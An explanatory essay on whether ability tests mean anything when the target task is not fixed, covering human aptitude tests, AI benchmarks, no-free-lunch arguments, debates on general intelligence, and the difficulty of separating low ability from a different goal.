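# Measuring ability when the target task is not fixed in advance

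## What can be left open when an ability is tested?

In an ability test, an examiner sets a task, scores the test-taker's performance, and treats the score as evidence of what the test-taker could do on other occasions. Psychologists began building such tests for people at the end of the nineteenth century. Others have since adapted them for animals, and researchers and companies now run their own versions on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The examiner usually names the task first, such as translating a page, reading an X-ray or driving a lorry. Some tests leave part of this open. The examiner may not know what tasks the test-taker will later face, may withhold the aim of the exercise, or may set no aim. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much a score from such a test can show.

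### A test with nothing left open

A typing test for a typing job leaves almost nothing open. For clerk-typists in the United States civil service, the Office of Personnel Management's *General Schedule Qualification Standards* require 40 words per minute on a five-minute sample with three or fewer errors. The agency knows the job, the applicant knows what counts, and the test is a small part of the job.

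An applicant's *performance* is what she types in those five minutes, and her *ability* is what she can do when she tries, on this occasion or another. A good typist may perform below her ability on an unfamiliar keyboard. OPM accepts a test result for three years, which makes sense only if five minutes of typing is evidence of an ability that lasts.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction in 1965 between competence and performance, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to both children and machines. A child may fail a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that another person can believe something untrue, only because the wording confused her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the others.

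A *task* is an environment together with a rule for scoring what happens in it. Here the environment is a keyboard, a text and a clock, and the score is based on the number of words and errors. A *goal* is what the test-taker is trying to achieve, which may not match the scoring rule. For example, an applicant who cares most about a clean page may type 36 words a minute without an error and fail, when she could have typed 45 with two errors and passed. The *target* is the work the employer is using the score to learn about, which here is the typing the job will require.

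One definition of ability that AI researchers use makes the role of the goal explicit. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability to do something if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at doing it when it "tries". The definition leaves open what is being tried, which the job description specifies in the typing test.

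### Three ways to open the test

In the first case, *undecided use*, the employer hires people now and assigns their jobs later. Armies have done this for over a century. *Predicting Readiness for Military Service* (Sellman, 2004) describes how the US armed forces test applicants, most of them fresh from high school and without work experience to judge, with the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), a set of ten short tests. More than 400,000 applicants for military service took it in 2003. According to the official ASVAB website, there are hundreds of jobs to fill, so for each cluster of occupations, each service adds up scores on the subtests that correlate best with job performance. The Marine Corps combines arithmetic reasoning, mechanical comprehension, electronics, and auto and shop knowledge for mechanical work, but verbal skill and mathematics knowledge for clerical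 work.

The AI counterpart is a general-purpose model, which a developer releases before anyone has settled what it is for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, mention children's stories, legal drafting, coding assistance and hiring among the uses of such models, and add that many ultimate uses are "hard, if not impossible, to foresee". Although the services do not know which job a recruit will take, they have the list of jobs and records of how earlier recruits performed in them. The developer of a general-purpose model has no complete list of its uses.

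An examiner can also set a job but give no instructions. The applicant types, and after each line the examiner says only "right" or "wrong". With a *hidden goal* like this, the examiner has fixed what counts as success but does not tell the test-taker. Neuropsychologists have long used a test of this kind, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the standard version, which *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* describes, a patient sorts up to 128 cards into four piles. The patient must work out from the examiner's "right" or "wrong" whether to sort by colour, form or number. After ten correct sorts in a row, the rule changes without warning. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments from 2026, tests AI agents in a similar way, without instructions.

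An examiner cannot give an animal instructions and has to use rewards instead, as the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo observes in *AI Evaluation* (2016). He also considered a change to an existing contest for game-playing programs, in which the organisers give each program the rules when a game starts. He suggested a harder version that withholds the rules, so that the program would have to learn the game from many matches.

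An examiner may want to test whether candidates can work out what is being assessed. *The Effect of a Dilemma*, a study of situational interviews (which ask candidates what they would do in a described situation), summarises research on this by Kleinmann and colleagues. Candidates who correctly identified the criterion behind the questions scored higher and also did better on the job. This could be a reason to hide the criterion, since the ability to identify it seems to be useful at work too. Another interpretation is that some candidates learn what the organisation values and fake their answers accordingly.

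Finally, a test can omit both the instructions and the examiner's rule, leaving the goal *self-chosen*. The applicant finds a keyboard in an empty room and may write a letter, make patterns out of punctuation marks, or leave. A child given a box of blocks without instructions is in the same position, as is an AI agent placed in a building game such as Minecraft without an assignment. An observer can record how high the child's tower stood and how long she kept building, but neither counts as success or failure until somebody decides what she was trying to do, or should have been trying to do. A self-chosen goal therefore differs from a hidden one like that of the card test, where an answer key exists but the patient doesn't have it.

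### What examiners put in the target's place

An examiner who doesn't know what the later work will be can instead test a *construct*, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that examiners infer from scores. For instance, *Long-Term Cognitive Outcomes of Esketamine Nasal Spray in Treatment-Resistant Depression* used the card test to assess set-shifting, the capacity to move from one rule to another, rather than skill at sorting cards.

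Constructs vary greatly in how much they cover beyond the test itself. Sellman pairs each ASVAB test with the construct behind it. For Arithmetic Reasoning, the construct is the ability to solve arithmetic word problems, which is little more than a description of the questions. By contrast, users of the army's Second World War classification test described it as a test of "general learning ability". A broader construct could be more useful to an employer who has not decided which jobs people will do, but it is harder to check.

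AI developers more often use a *benchmark*, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as a standardised, often quantitative test on a fixed set of tasks meant to represent real-world usage. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, has been used as a benchmark. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that averaged 79.8% on AIME problems. This average does not allow an informed estimate of whether the model will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard.

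An average of this kind always rests on a *task distribution*, a set of possible tasks with a weight or probability for each. In simplified notation, Hernández-Orallo's formula for the average is

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, r_i$$

where A is the test-taker's average, n the number of tasks in the set, wᵢ the weight of task i (the weights add up to 1), and rᵢ the result to expect from the test-taker on that task. The weights are easy to overlook and can decide the outcome. Suppose that one typist scores 0.9 on letters and 0.5 on tables of figures, and another scores 0.7 on both. In an office where letters make up 80% of the work, the first typist averages 0.82 and the second 0.70. In an office where tables make up 80%, the first drops to 0.58 and the second stays at 0.70. Neither typist has changed. An employer who does not yet know which office will receive the new typist does not know the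 weights, and therefore cannot say who is better.

The choice of questions in a benchmark determines how much weight each kind of task gets. This is enough for some predictions. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly should do about as well on further questions from the same set. But real-world tasks do not come from that set, so the score predicts performance on them only if the set is a good proxy.

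### Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation

Much of the later AI literature builds on a distinction in Hernández-Orallo's paper, which began as a lecture in 2014. *Task-oriented evaluation* measures how well a system does a specified job. *Ability-oriented evaluation* characterises a system by what it can do or learn to do, including work it was not designed for. Hernández-Orallo thinks specialised systems call for task-oriented evaluation and general systems for ability-oriented evaluation.

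Hernández-Orallo ties the choice to how one defines AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined it in 1968 as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in humans. By that definition, progress has been impressive, and a list of tasks is the natural way to measure it. Hernández-Orallo also gives a second definition, under which AI aims to build machines that can handle tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". A list that the designers have seen in advance can't test for that, because they can prepare the machine for every task on it.

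A 2003 program by Sanghi and Dowe used fewer than 1,000 lines of code to recognise familiar types of IQ question and apply a ready-made method to each. Across twelve tests it averaged a little over 96, close to the human norm of 100, with scores ranging from 59 to 112.5. Sanghi and Dowe said that it was not intelligent. A person with the same score could probably do many other things, while the program could do nothing else, and the score alone does not show this difference.

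Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability may be necessary for a task without being sufficient, as spatial ability is for driving. Tasks are the instruments for measuring this construct. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a system's capabilities more plainly as the range of tasks or functions it can perform and how competently it performs them. The two definitions give much the same answer when the tasks are known. They differ when a system's use is undecided, because an examiner cannot test it on tasks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a property of the system might be relevant to those tasks.

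In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a later chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo notes that examiners usually assess people by their abilities and skills, and only occasionally by a specific job task such as driving a lorry. AI has usually been assessed by specific tasks instead. He thinks this is a poor habit, since computers passed the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but needed another twenty years to do so at Go.

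Zhou and colleagues, Hernández-Orallo among them, have since turned the ability-oriented approach into a working method and tried it on 15 language models and 63 tasks. They rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and estimate each model's level on the same scales. In their simplest illustration, with four scales, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail because its second ability is only 2 where the question demands 4, and the same gap explains the failure.

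The approach still requires someone to decide which abilities to distinguish and which exercises call for them. Hernández-Orallo concedes that this kind of evaluation is harder because the task is not clearly defined. Research on human intelligence appears to offer a way to avoid these choices through the general factor, a single statistical variable behind much of the overlap between people's scores on different tests. The general factor may not in fact remove the need for them.

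### Why the question arises, and what the evidence has to settle

Examiners test ability because they usually have to make a decision before they can observe performance. An army can't let recruits work for two years in every trade before assigning them, and a regulator can't watch every use of an AI model before judging what it can do. A California bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm. Wang and colleagues use the bill to show how much older evaluation methods took for granted. Evaluators of a system that predicts loan defaults know its purpose and range of inputs, and they have past cases with known outcomes. They have none of this for a general-purpose model, so they fall back on broad properties such as reasoning, whose link to specific real-world tasks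 Wang and colleagues consider often tenuous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results in controlled tests and performance in real-world settings.

Leaving the target task open raises three questions, and evidence on one does not settle the others. The most basic is whether a score means anything without a target. If every ability is an ability to do something in particular, then "general learning ability" is either shorthand for a list of things to learn or an empty phrase. The second question, which is empirical, is whether the score predicts performance on tasks that came up only after the test. A test might do so even if no one can say what it measures, and a sound theory behind a test does not guarantee that it will. The third question is who supplies the target when the test does not name one. It could be the designer who picked the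 questions, the employer or regulator who sets the pass mark, an observer who decides, for example, that a tall tower is better than a wide one, or the test-taker.

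## Does every ability have to be an ability to do something in particular?

A person can be able to swim or to read a balance sheet, but "She is able" sounds unfinished on its own. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued from this that an ability test without a target measures nothing. Depending on the argument, the examiner might have to name a single task or only a broad set of tasks.

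### What comes after "able to"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), an ability is a power that relates an agent to an action. Speaking French is an ability in this sense, but understanding French is not, because understanding a sentence is not usually an action. The main philosophical analyses all include the action, and the two below can't be applied unless it is specified. Under the conditional analysis, a person has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. Under the "success view" that Romy Jaster defended in 2020, she has the ability if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do A.

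The success view handles a case that troubles the conditional analysis, in which a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. The conditional analysis implies that she lacked the ability, although most people would say that she had it and failed to use it. On Jaster's version of the success view, one miss among many successes changes little. Her version is also closer to what testers do, since they can estimate the proportion of successes by repeating a trial. But besides naming the action, someone has to decide which situations are relevant (calm greens only, or windy ones too) and how much each kind counts. Even the ability to sink a putt is therefore an ability across a range of situations.

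Psychologists use "general ability" to mean an ability that extends over different kinds of task, but philosophers use the term differently. They say that a trained tennis player who is miles from any court, without a racquet, has the *general* ability to serve but lacks the *specific* ability, which she would have if she were standing at the line with a racquet and ball. The philosopher Simon Kittle also distinguishes *global* abilities, which a person can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from *local* ones, which need favourable conditions. A player who can serve in wind, in rain and with a borrowed racquet has an ability that is both general and global in these senses, but it is still an ability to serve and doesn't extend to other kinds of task.

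But grammar doesn't limit how broad the action can be. "Able to" can be followed by "solve arithmetic word problems", "learn a trade", or just "solve problems". The army's wartime phrase "general learning ability" also describes an ability to do something, because learning is something people do. Anyone who objects to the phrase has to argue that it is too vague to score.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context. They adapt an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which three men have Alzheimer's disease. Otto has no aids but eventually finds his museum in Manhattan, because the street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto has directions in a notebook and arrives sooner. Wotto has lost his phone in the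 woods and wanders at random. The three have the same impairment, and their success differs because of the notebook and the streets. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence can only be defined relative to some set of tasks, and that there is no disposition to perform tasks in general.

A critic might answer that an ability can depend on surroundings without including them. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle raise this objection themselves, and propose to leave out whatever an agent needs for every type of task, such as air, and to include what it needs for one type, such as the notebook. They admit that this rule will not settle every case. An examiner can leave the matter open, because she only needs to know that the ability depends on context. She can limit her report to how Otto did in Manhattan without a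 notebook.

Another objection matters more for testing. If every change of context creates a new bearer of intelligence, Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening are different cases, and no result applies beyond the moment of the test. Barack and Jaegle reply that some features of a situation can vary without making it a new context, but they decline to say which. If an examiner may ignore the time of day, perhaps she may also ignore the difference between Manhattan and another city built on a grid, in which case her claim covers many places. Their argument rules out an ability that isn't tied to any set of tasks, but it doesn't limit how large that set can be.

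### When the weights matter and when they do not

The earlier example of the two typists showed that the mix of work can decide who is better. The exact point at which the order changes is easy to calculate. Suppose that test-taker A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while B scores 0.6 and 0.7. If w is the weight of the first task and 1 − w the weight of the second, their averages are

$$\bar{A} = 0.9w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.6w$$

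$$\bar{B} = 0.6w + 0.7(1-w) = 0.7 - 0.1w$$

A leads when 0.3 + 0.6w is greater than 0.7 − 0.1w, which means when w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

Now add a third test-taker, C, who scores 0.5 on the first task and 0.2 on the second.

| Weight of the first task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.675 | 0.275 |
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.425 |

C scores below both A and B on every task, so C comes last in every row and would come last under any other weights. When one test-taker does better than another on every task in a set, the first *dominates* the second. An examiner who knows only the set of tasks can therefore say that A and B are better than C at them.

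Another advantage of dominance over averages is that it doesn't require a tenth of a point to be worth the same on both tasks. If a stricter marker lowers the second-task scores of A, B and C from 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, A overtakes B at a first-task weight of one half instead of four-sevenths, although nobody has performed differently. A and B still dominate C, because dominance depends only on who did better on each task.

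The drawback is that dominance gets rarer as the set of tasks grows. If results on different tasks were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two test-takers would lead on both tasks in a set of two half the time, but on every task in a set of ten only once in 512 comparisons. Dominance also depends on which tasks are in the set. C might be far ahead of A and B on a third task that the examiner left out, and would win if that task were included and given enough weight.

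Barack and Jaegle deny that there is a single ranking to discover when neither test-taker dominates. They borrow a contrast from Crosby and Shevlin between a "Resilient Expert", who does reasonably well in many conditions, and a "Fragile Genius", who does superbly in a few. We can compare the two condition by condition, but we can't say which is more intelligent until we choose how to weight the conditions. This is right for cases like A and B but not for C, so only some comparisons of ability need weights.

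### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems provide a mathematical argument for the same dependence. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved such theorems for learning, and in 1997 he and William Macready published a counterpart for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem. In the learning version, all learners have the same expected error on unseen cases when averaged uniformly over every function they might have to learn.

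For example, a function might label each of three mushrooms as safe or unsafe to eat. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. A learner sees the labels for the first two mushrooms and has to predict the third. The "copier" predicts that the third label will match the second, and the "contrarian" predicts the opposite.

| First | Second | Third | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
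| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each is right four times out of eight. A cleverer rule would do no better, because whatever the first two answers are, exactly two of the eight functions fit them. Those two disagree about the third mushroom, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

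The theorem seems to imply that no learner is better than another until somebody specifies what there is to learn. The usual reply is that the uniform average does not describe the world in which anyone tests. Mushrooms that grow together are often of the same kind, so "all safe" and "all unsafe" should count for more than the other functions. If these two have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each, the copier is right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian one-third. The uniform average is itself a strange task distribution. With twenty mushrooms there are more than a million functions, most of them as patternless as coin tosses, and the theorem gives each the same weight as "all safe".

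The reply defeats the conclusion that all learners are equally good, but it relies on an assumption about which functions are likely. An examiner who calls the copier a good learner assumes that later cases will have the regularities that make copying work. This assumption can cover a very wide range of tasks, as long as they share those regularities. If the learner's use is undecided, she has to make the assumption about tasks that nobody has listed.

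### Majumdar's four specifications

Majumdar (2026) tries to turn this dependence into a general result about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most of what people can do. The paper, *The Relativity of AGI*, is a January preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Majumdar argues that "this system is AGI" is undefined until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and computation. For the civil service typing test, these would be the texts an applicant might get, how often each kind comes up, the count of words and errors, and the five-minute limit.

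He begins with popular definitions. "Human-level" intelligence has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and tools. A system that can solve any problem is impossible, because some well-defined problems have no general method of solution. If we restrict the problems until such a system becomes possible, he writes, all the substance of the definition is in the restriction. He uses the no free lunch theorems to reject the idea of a system that can learn anything.

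His own definition consists of nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning between tasks, and robustness to small changes. In simplified notation, the condition for breadth is

$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(s(\tau) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where τ is a task drawn from the distribution μ, s(τ) is the system's score on it within the budget, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of failures that the examiner tolerates. With δ at 0.05, the system has to pass on at least 95% of the tasks it might draw.

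Several of the theorems add little to this definition. To prove that generality is relative, Majumdar takes one task that a system does well and another that it does badly, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. The system then qualifies as general under a distribution that puts all the weight on the first task, but not under one that puts it all on the second. This follows almost directly from defining generality by a distribution. The proof also counts a distribution with a single task as a test of generality, which few people who use the word would accept.

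Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can destroy generality. His proof moves some weight onto a task the system fails, and it works only if he moves more than the tolerance, δ. If δ is 5%, a system that fails nothing still counts as general until more than 5% of the weight has moved. A system that already fails 4% of the time would stop counting as general after a shift of slightly more than 1%. Only a system exactly at the limit is as fragile as he suggests, and the same is true of any exam with a pass mark.

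The theorem on robustness has a more serious fault, which is that its proof is valid only if the examiner tolerates no failures. The theorem states that a system fails the condition for robustness if a change to the tasks has any chance of lowering the score by more than the permitted margin. But that condition also allows a share of failures, so a system passes if a change lowers the score too much on 1% of tasks and the examiner tolerates 5%.

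Another of Majumdar's theorems supports less than he claims. He shows that for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average a system can get under any weighting of the tasks is its score on its worst task. He infers that no system can count as general by exceeding a fixed threshold under every weighting. But B exceeds a threshold of 0.5 under every weighting, because its worst score is 0.6. The worst scores of A and C are 0.3 and 0.2. An examiner can therefore rank all three by their worst scores without choosing weights, provided that she has fixed the set of tasks and trusts the scores to be comparable.

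Majumdar acknowledges that this kind of worst-case standard is "formally well-defined", but rejects it because adding one task chosen to defeat the system would lower the result. That is a good reason not to use it for a large and open set of tasks, where nearly every test-taker will fail something, but it does not make the standard meaningless. His argument is therefore convincing for the set of tasks, the measure and the budget, but not for the distribution, because some statements about ability don't need one.

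### LeCun, Hassabis and the specialised human

Two AI researchers argued publicly about the same question in December 2025. Yann LeCun, then about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. He said that humans play chess badly, for instance, because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that people don't notice this specialisation because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", and there are many that they cannot imagine.

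Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it learns, as the no free lunch theorem implies. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains come close to being such systems. He answered the point about chess by saying it is remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented the game at all.

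Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors continued the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which answers both Hassabis and Elon Musk, who had sided with him. They argue that even if brains could in principle compute anything, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible functions. They also say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess compared with the best computers.

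The chess example confuses how well someone does a task with how many tasks they can do. Comparing Carlsen with machines instead of club players changes what "good" means, but not his ability. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues also mention, is better evidence that human abilities have limits, because bats do it well and people do not. The argument from the space of functions has a different weakness. The human share is tiny only if every function counts equally, including the countless patternless ones, and the same assumption made no free lunch look so destructive.

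Hassabis's criterion has its own problem, because it removes the limits on resources that matter in any test. An ordinary computer can also carry out any computation, given enough memory and the right program, but nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. His emphasis on learning narrows the claim, but allowing "enough" resources leaves out how quickly a system learns and how much data it needs.

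In Majumdar's terms, the two sides choose different sets of tasks and different budgets. LeCun and his co-authors consider all possible functions and keep human limits on time and memory, while Hassabis considers everything computable and lifts those limits. Their verdicts on human generality can therefore both be true, and both sides describe ability in relation to a set of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure this intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They think this avoids an endless list of tests, because nobody has to check every skill in advance. They also think it doesn't require one system to have every skill at once, which they consider impossible with finite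 resources. They argue that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs.

Speed of learning still has to be speed at learning something. If one system learns a language in two weeks and an instrument in forty, and another takes ten weeks for each, which one learns faster depends on how much each skill counts. The examiner also has to decide how well a system must play the instrument before it counts as having learned it. For tasks outside the human range, the definition depends on the word "utility". Goldfeder and colleagues leave that word undefined because they say the choice of definition makes little difference to their argument, but it matters a great deal to a tester, who would have to use it to choose the tasks.

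Their case for specialisation is also hard to test as it stands. They argue that a system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This assumes that what the system learns for one task is of no use for another, although they accept elsewhere that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They describe models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as proof that specialisation wins. But if a single system with many specialised parts counts as specialised, it is hard to think of a broadly capable system that would not.

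### Does a fixed goal already restrict intelligence?

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that this well-known definition is too narrow because it assumes that the agent's goals are given. Defining a goal means defining a problem to be solved, and in their view general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent forms or identifies the problem.

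They consider whether giving the agent a "universal goal" that includes all others would escape the restriction. They dismiss this as absurd, because whatever the agent did towards some of these goals would harm its progress towards the rest. The reasoning resembles the "no free lunch" theorems. If every goal counts equally, and so does its opposite, no course of action is better than any other. An agent can act intelligently only once it has a perspective from which some outcomes matter more. They consider the gradual formation of this perspective to be a kind of intelligence itself, as when a baby learns to talk before anything it says is clear.

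Ordinary tests state the problem to be solved, so they miss useful things that people do unasked. Suppose two mechanics both repair the fault on the job sheet, and one also notices that the cable of the workshop's lift is fraying. An examiner who scores only the job sheet will rate them equally, although the one who noticed the cable has done something valuable that nobody asked for.

An examiner who wants to give credit for noticing things outside the set task has to widen her target to include whatever she thinks is worth noticing. Otherwise, a mechanic who reports every scratch on the wall will get the highest score. Weinbaum and Veitas do not offer a standard for what is worth noticing. They describe how intelligence comes about, and they accept that nobody can ever speak clearly about their concept. Their criticism gives reason to doubt that a test with a stated goal captures everything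 people mean by intelligence, but it does not provide a way to measure ability with no tasks in mind.

### One fixed task or some set of tasks

An examiner could draw a strong or a weak conclusion from these arguments. The strong one is that ability exists only in relation to one fixed task, so she can use a test to learn about typing or chess but not about anything broader. The weak one is that any statement about ability refers to some set of tasks, which may be large and varied.

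The strong claim is poorly supported. Even sinking a putt covers a range of situations, and the fact that A and B both outperform C is a fact about two tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems allow a learner to do well on any number of tasks that share a pattern, and Majumdar's definition can cover a family of any size. Barack and Jaegle come closest to the strong claim when they argue that a collection of tests is one specific task, that of getting the best total score on the collection. We can use the word "task" this way, but one task can then contain a thousand exercises with nothing else in common, so the claim no longer rules out broad abilities. This usage also leaves out comparisons by dominance, which don't use a total score.

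The weak claim withstands all the objections. It requires a set of tasks, but a description can define the set without listing every task. "Arithmetic word problems that fit on one page", for example, includes problems nobody has written yet, and an examiner could draw a sample from that set today. She can therefore meet the requirement even if nobody has decided how the score will be used, as long as she can describe the kind of work that might come up and defend that description. A broader description is more likely to cover the eventual job, but it also makes it less likely that one candidate will beat another on every task, so more of her decisions will depend on how she weights the tasks.

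## Can low ability be told apart from a different goal?

Even when an examiner has described the tasks well, she can misread a low score, because the test-taker may have been unable to reach the examiner's goal or may have been pursuing a different one. The applicant who typed 36 words a minute without an error failed the civil service test because she cared more about a clean page than about speed. She would have got the same result if she had been unable to type any faster. High scores are less ambiguous, because few test-takers do well at a difficult task without trying.

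### One choice, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone cannot distinguish low ability from a different goal. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes an agent's behaviour and infers its *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and bias. The observer sees neither the reward function nor the planner, and at best learns the *policy*, the rule for what the agent does in every situation.

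Suppose a test-taker faces two doors with a prize behind the right-hand one, and always opens the left-hand one. The examiner counts every trial as a failure, but at least three combinations of reward and planner fit this behavior.

| Planner | Value of left door | Value of right door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: picks the highest value | 1 | 0 | left |
| Perverse: picks the lowest value | −1 | 0 | left |
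| Indifferent: picks left whatever the values | 0 | 0 | left |

The perfect planner has no lack of ability, only a different goal from the examiner's. The perverse planner shares her goal and chooses as badly as possible. The indifferent planner has no goal. The perverse account works for any behaviour, because reversing both the reward and the way the planner responds to it leaves the choice unchanged. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, then

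$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

where R is the reward function and π the policy.

More trials do not remove the ambiguity, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole policy. If the examiner moves the prize to the left and the test-taker switches to the right, she can adapt all three explanations to fit a test-taker that avoids the prize. But she does learn something about ability, because a test-taker that avoids the prize twenty times in a row can almost certainly tell where it is. Guessing would produce that result about once in a million attempts.

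An examiner who only wants to predict the next choice can also ignore the ambiguity, because the test-taker will choose the door without the prize either way. The ambiguity matters when she wants to know what the test-taker would do if it wanted the prize. An ability test is meant to measure this, according to the conditional analysis, which defines ability by what someone would do if she tried.

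### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. "Always go left" is a very short program. "Value left at 1, and pick the highest value" is only slightly longer, and the perverse version adds two minus signs. For a person with a complicated policy, the same three explanations are little longer than the policy itself. A realistic account of her goals and biases would be much longer, because it would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number influences what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine.

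The argument about realistic accounts is open to doubt. A realistic account may be long and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, if her behaviour really comes from the goals and biases it describes. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is not the shortest. Their result about the perverse twin is firmer. Reversing both signs adds so little length that a preference for simplicity gives no strong reason to choose between a goal and its opposite, and the choice of programming language could decide which program is shorter.

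They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. An examiner who dismisses the perverse planner as absurd is making a normative assumption.

A common assumption is that agents usually choose what is better for them but make random mistakes. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a standard formula of this kind, which for two doors reduces to

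$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta v}}$$

where v is how much more the test-taker values the right door, and β, which must be positive, is how reliably it acts on its values. This excludes the perverse planner, but it doesn't separate ability from motivation. A test-taker that opens the right door 73% of the time has βv = 1. It could be a reliable chooser that hardly cares (β = 5, v = 0.2) or an unreliable one that cares a great deal (β = 0.5, v = 2).

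The examiner can separate them by adding a reward that both choosers value at 1. The reliable chooser would then open the right door more than 99% of the time, and the unreliable one about 82%. She has to assume that the extra reward is worth the same to each.

The assumption that mistakes are random fails when they are systematic, but an observer who knows the bias can use it to infer the agent's goal. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards it prefers, so its behaviour does not reveal its preference. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does reveal its preference.

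### Paying people to try

Psychologists have used extra rewards in this way to test whether low intelligence scores reflect low effort. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) pooled results from 46 samples that compared people tested with and without incentives. It estimated that incentives raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011) reported a gain of about four points for people with above-average scores and almost fifteen for those below average. If these figures were right, many low scores would reflect motivation more than intelligence.

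According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), the data pooled for this estimate included a 1978 paper by Stephen Breuning, a psychologist whom a federal investigation had found to have fabricated results in other work. The journal had since retracted that paper. When Duckworth and her co-authors removed it, the effect shrank but remained statistically significant. They also found strong signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the effect was about 0.16 standard deviations and no longer significant, and they retracted the whole article.

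The article's other study did not depend on Breuning's data. Observers watched videos of adolescent boys taking an IQ test and rated how motivated the boys seemed. Those who seemed more motivated did better, but they may have looked motivated because they found the questions easy.

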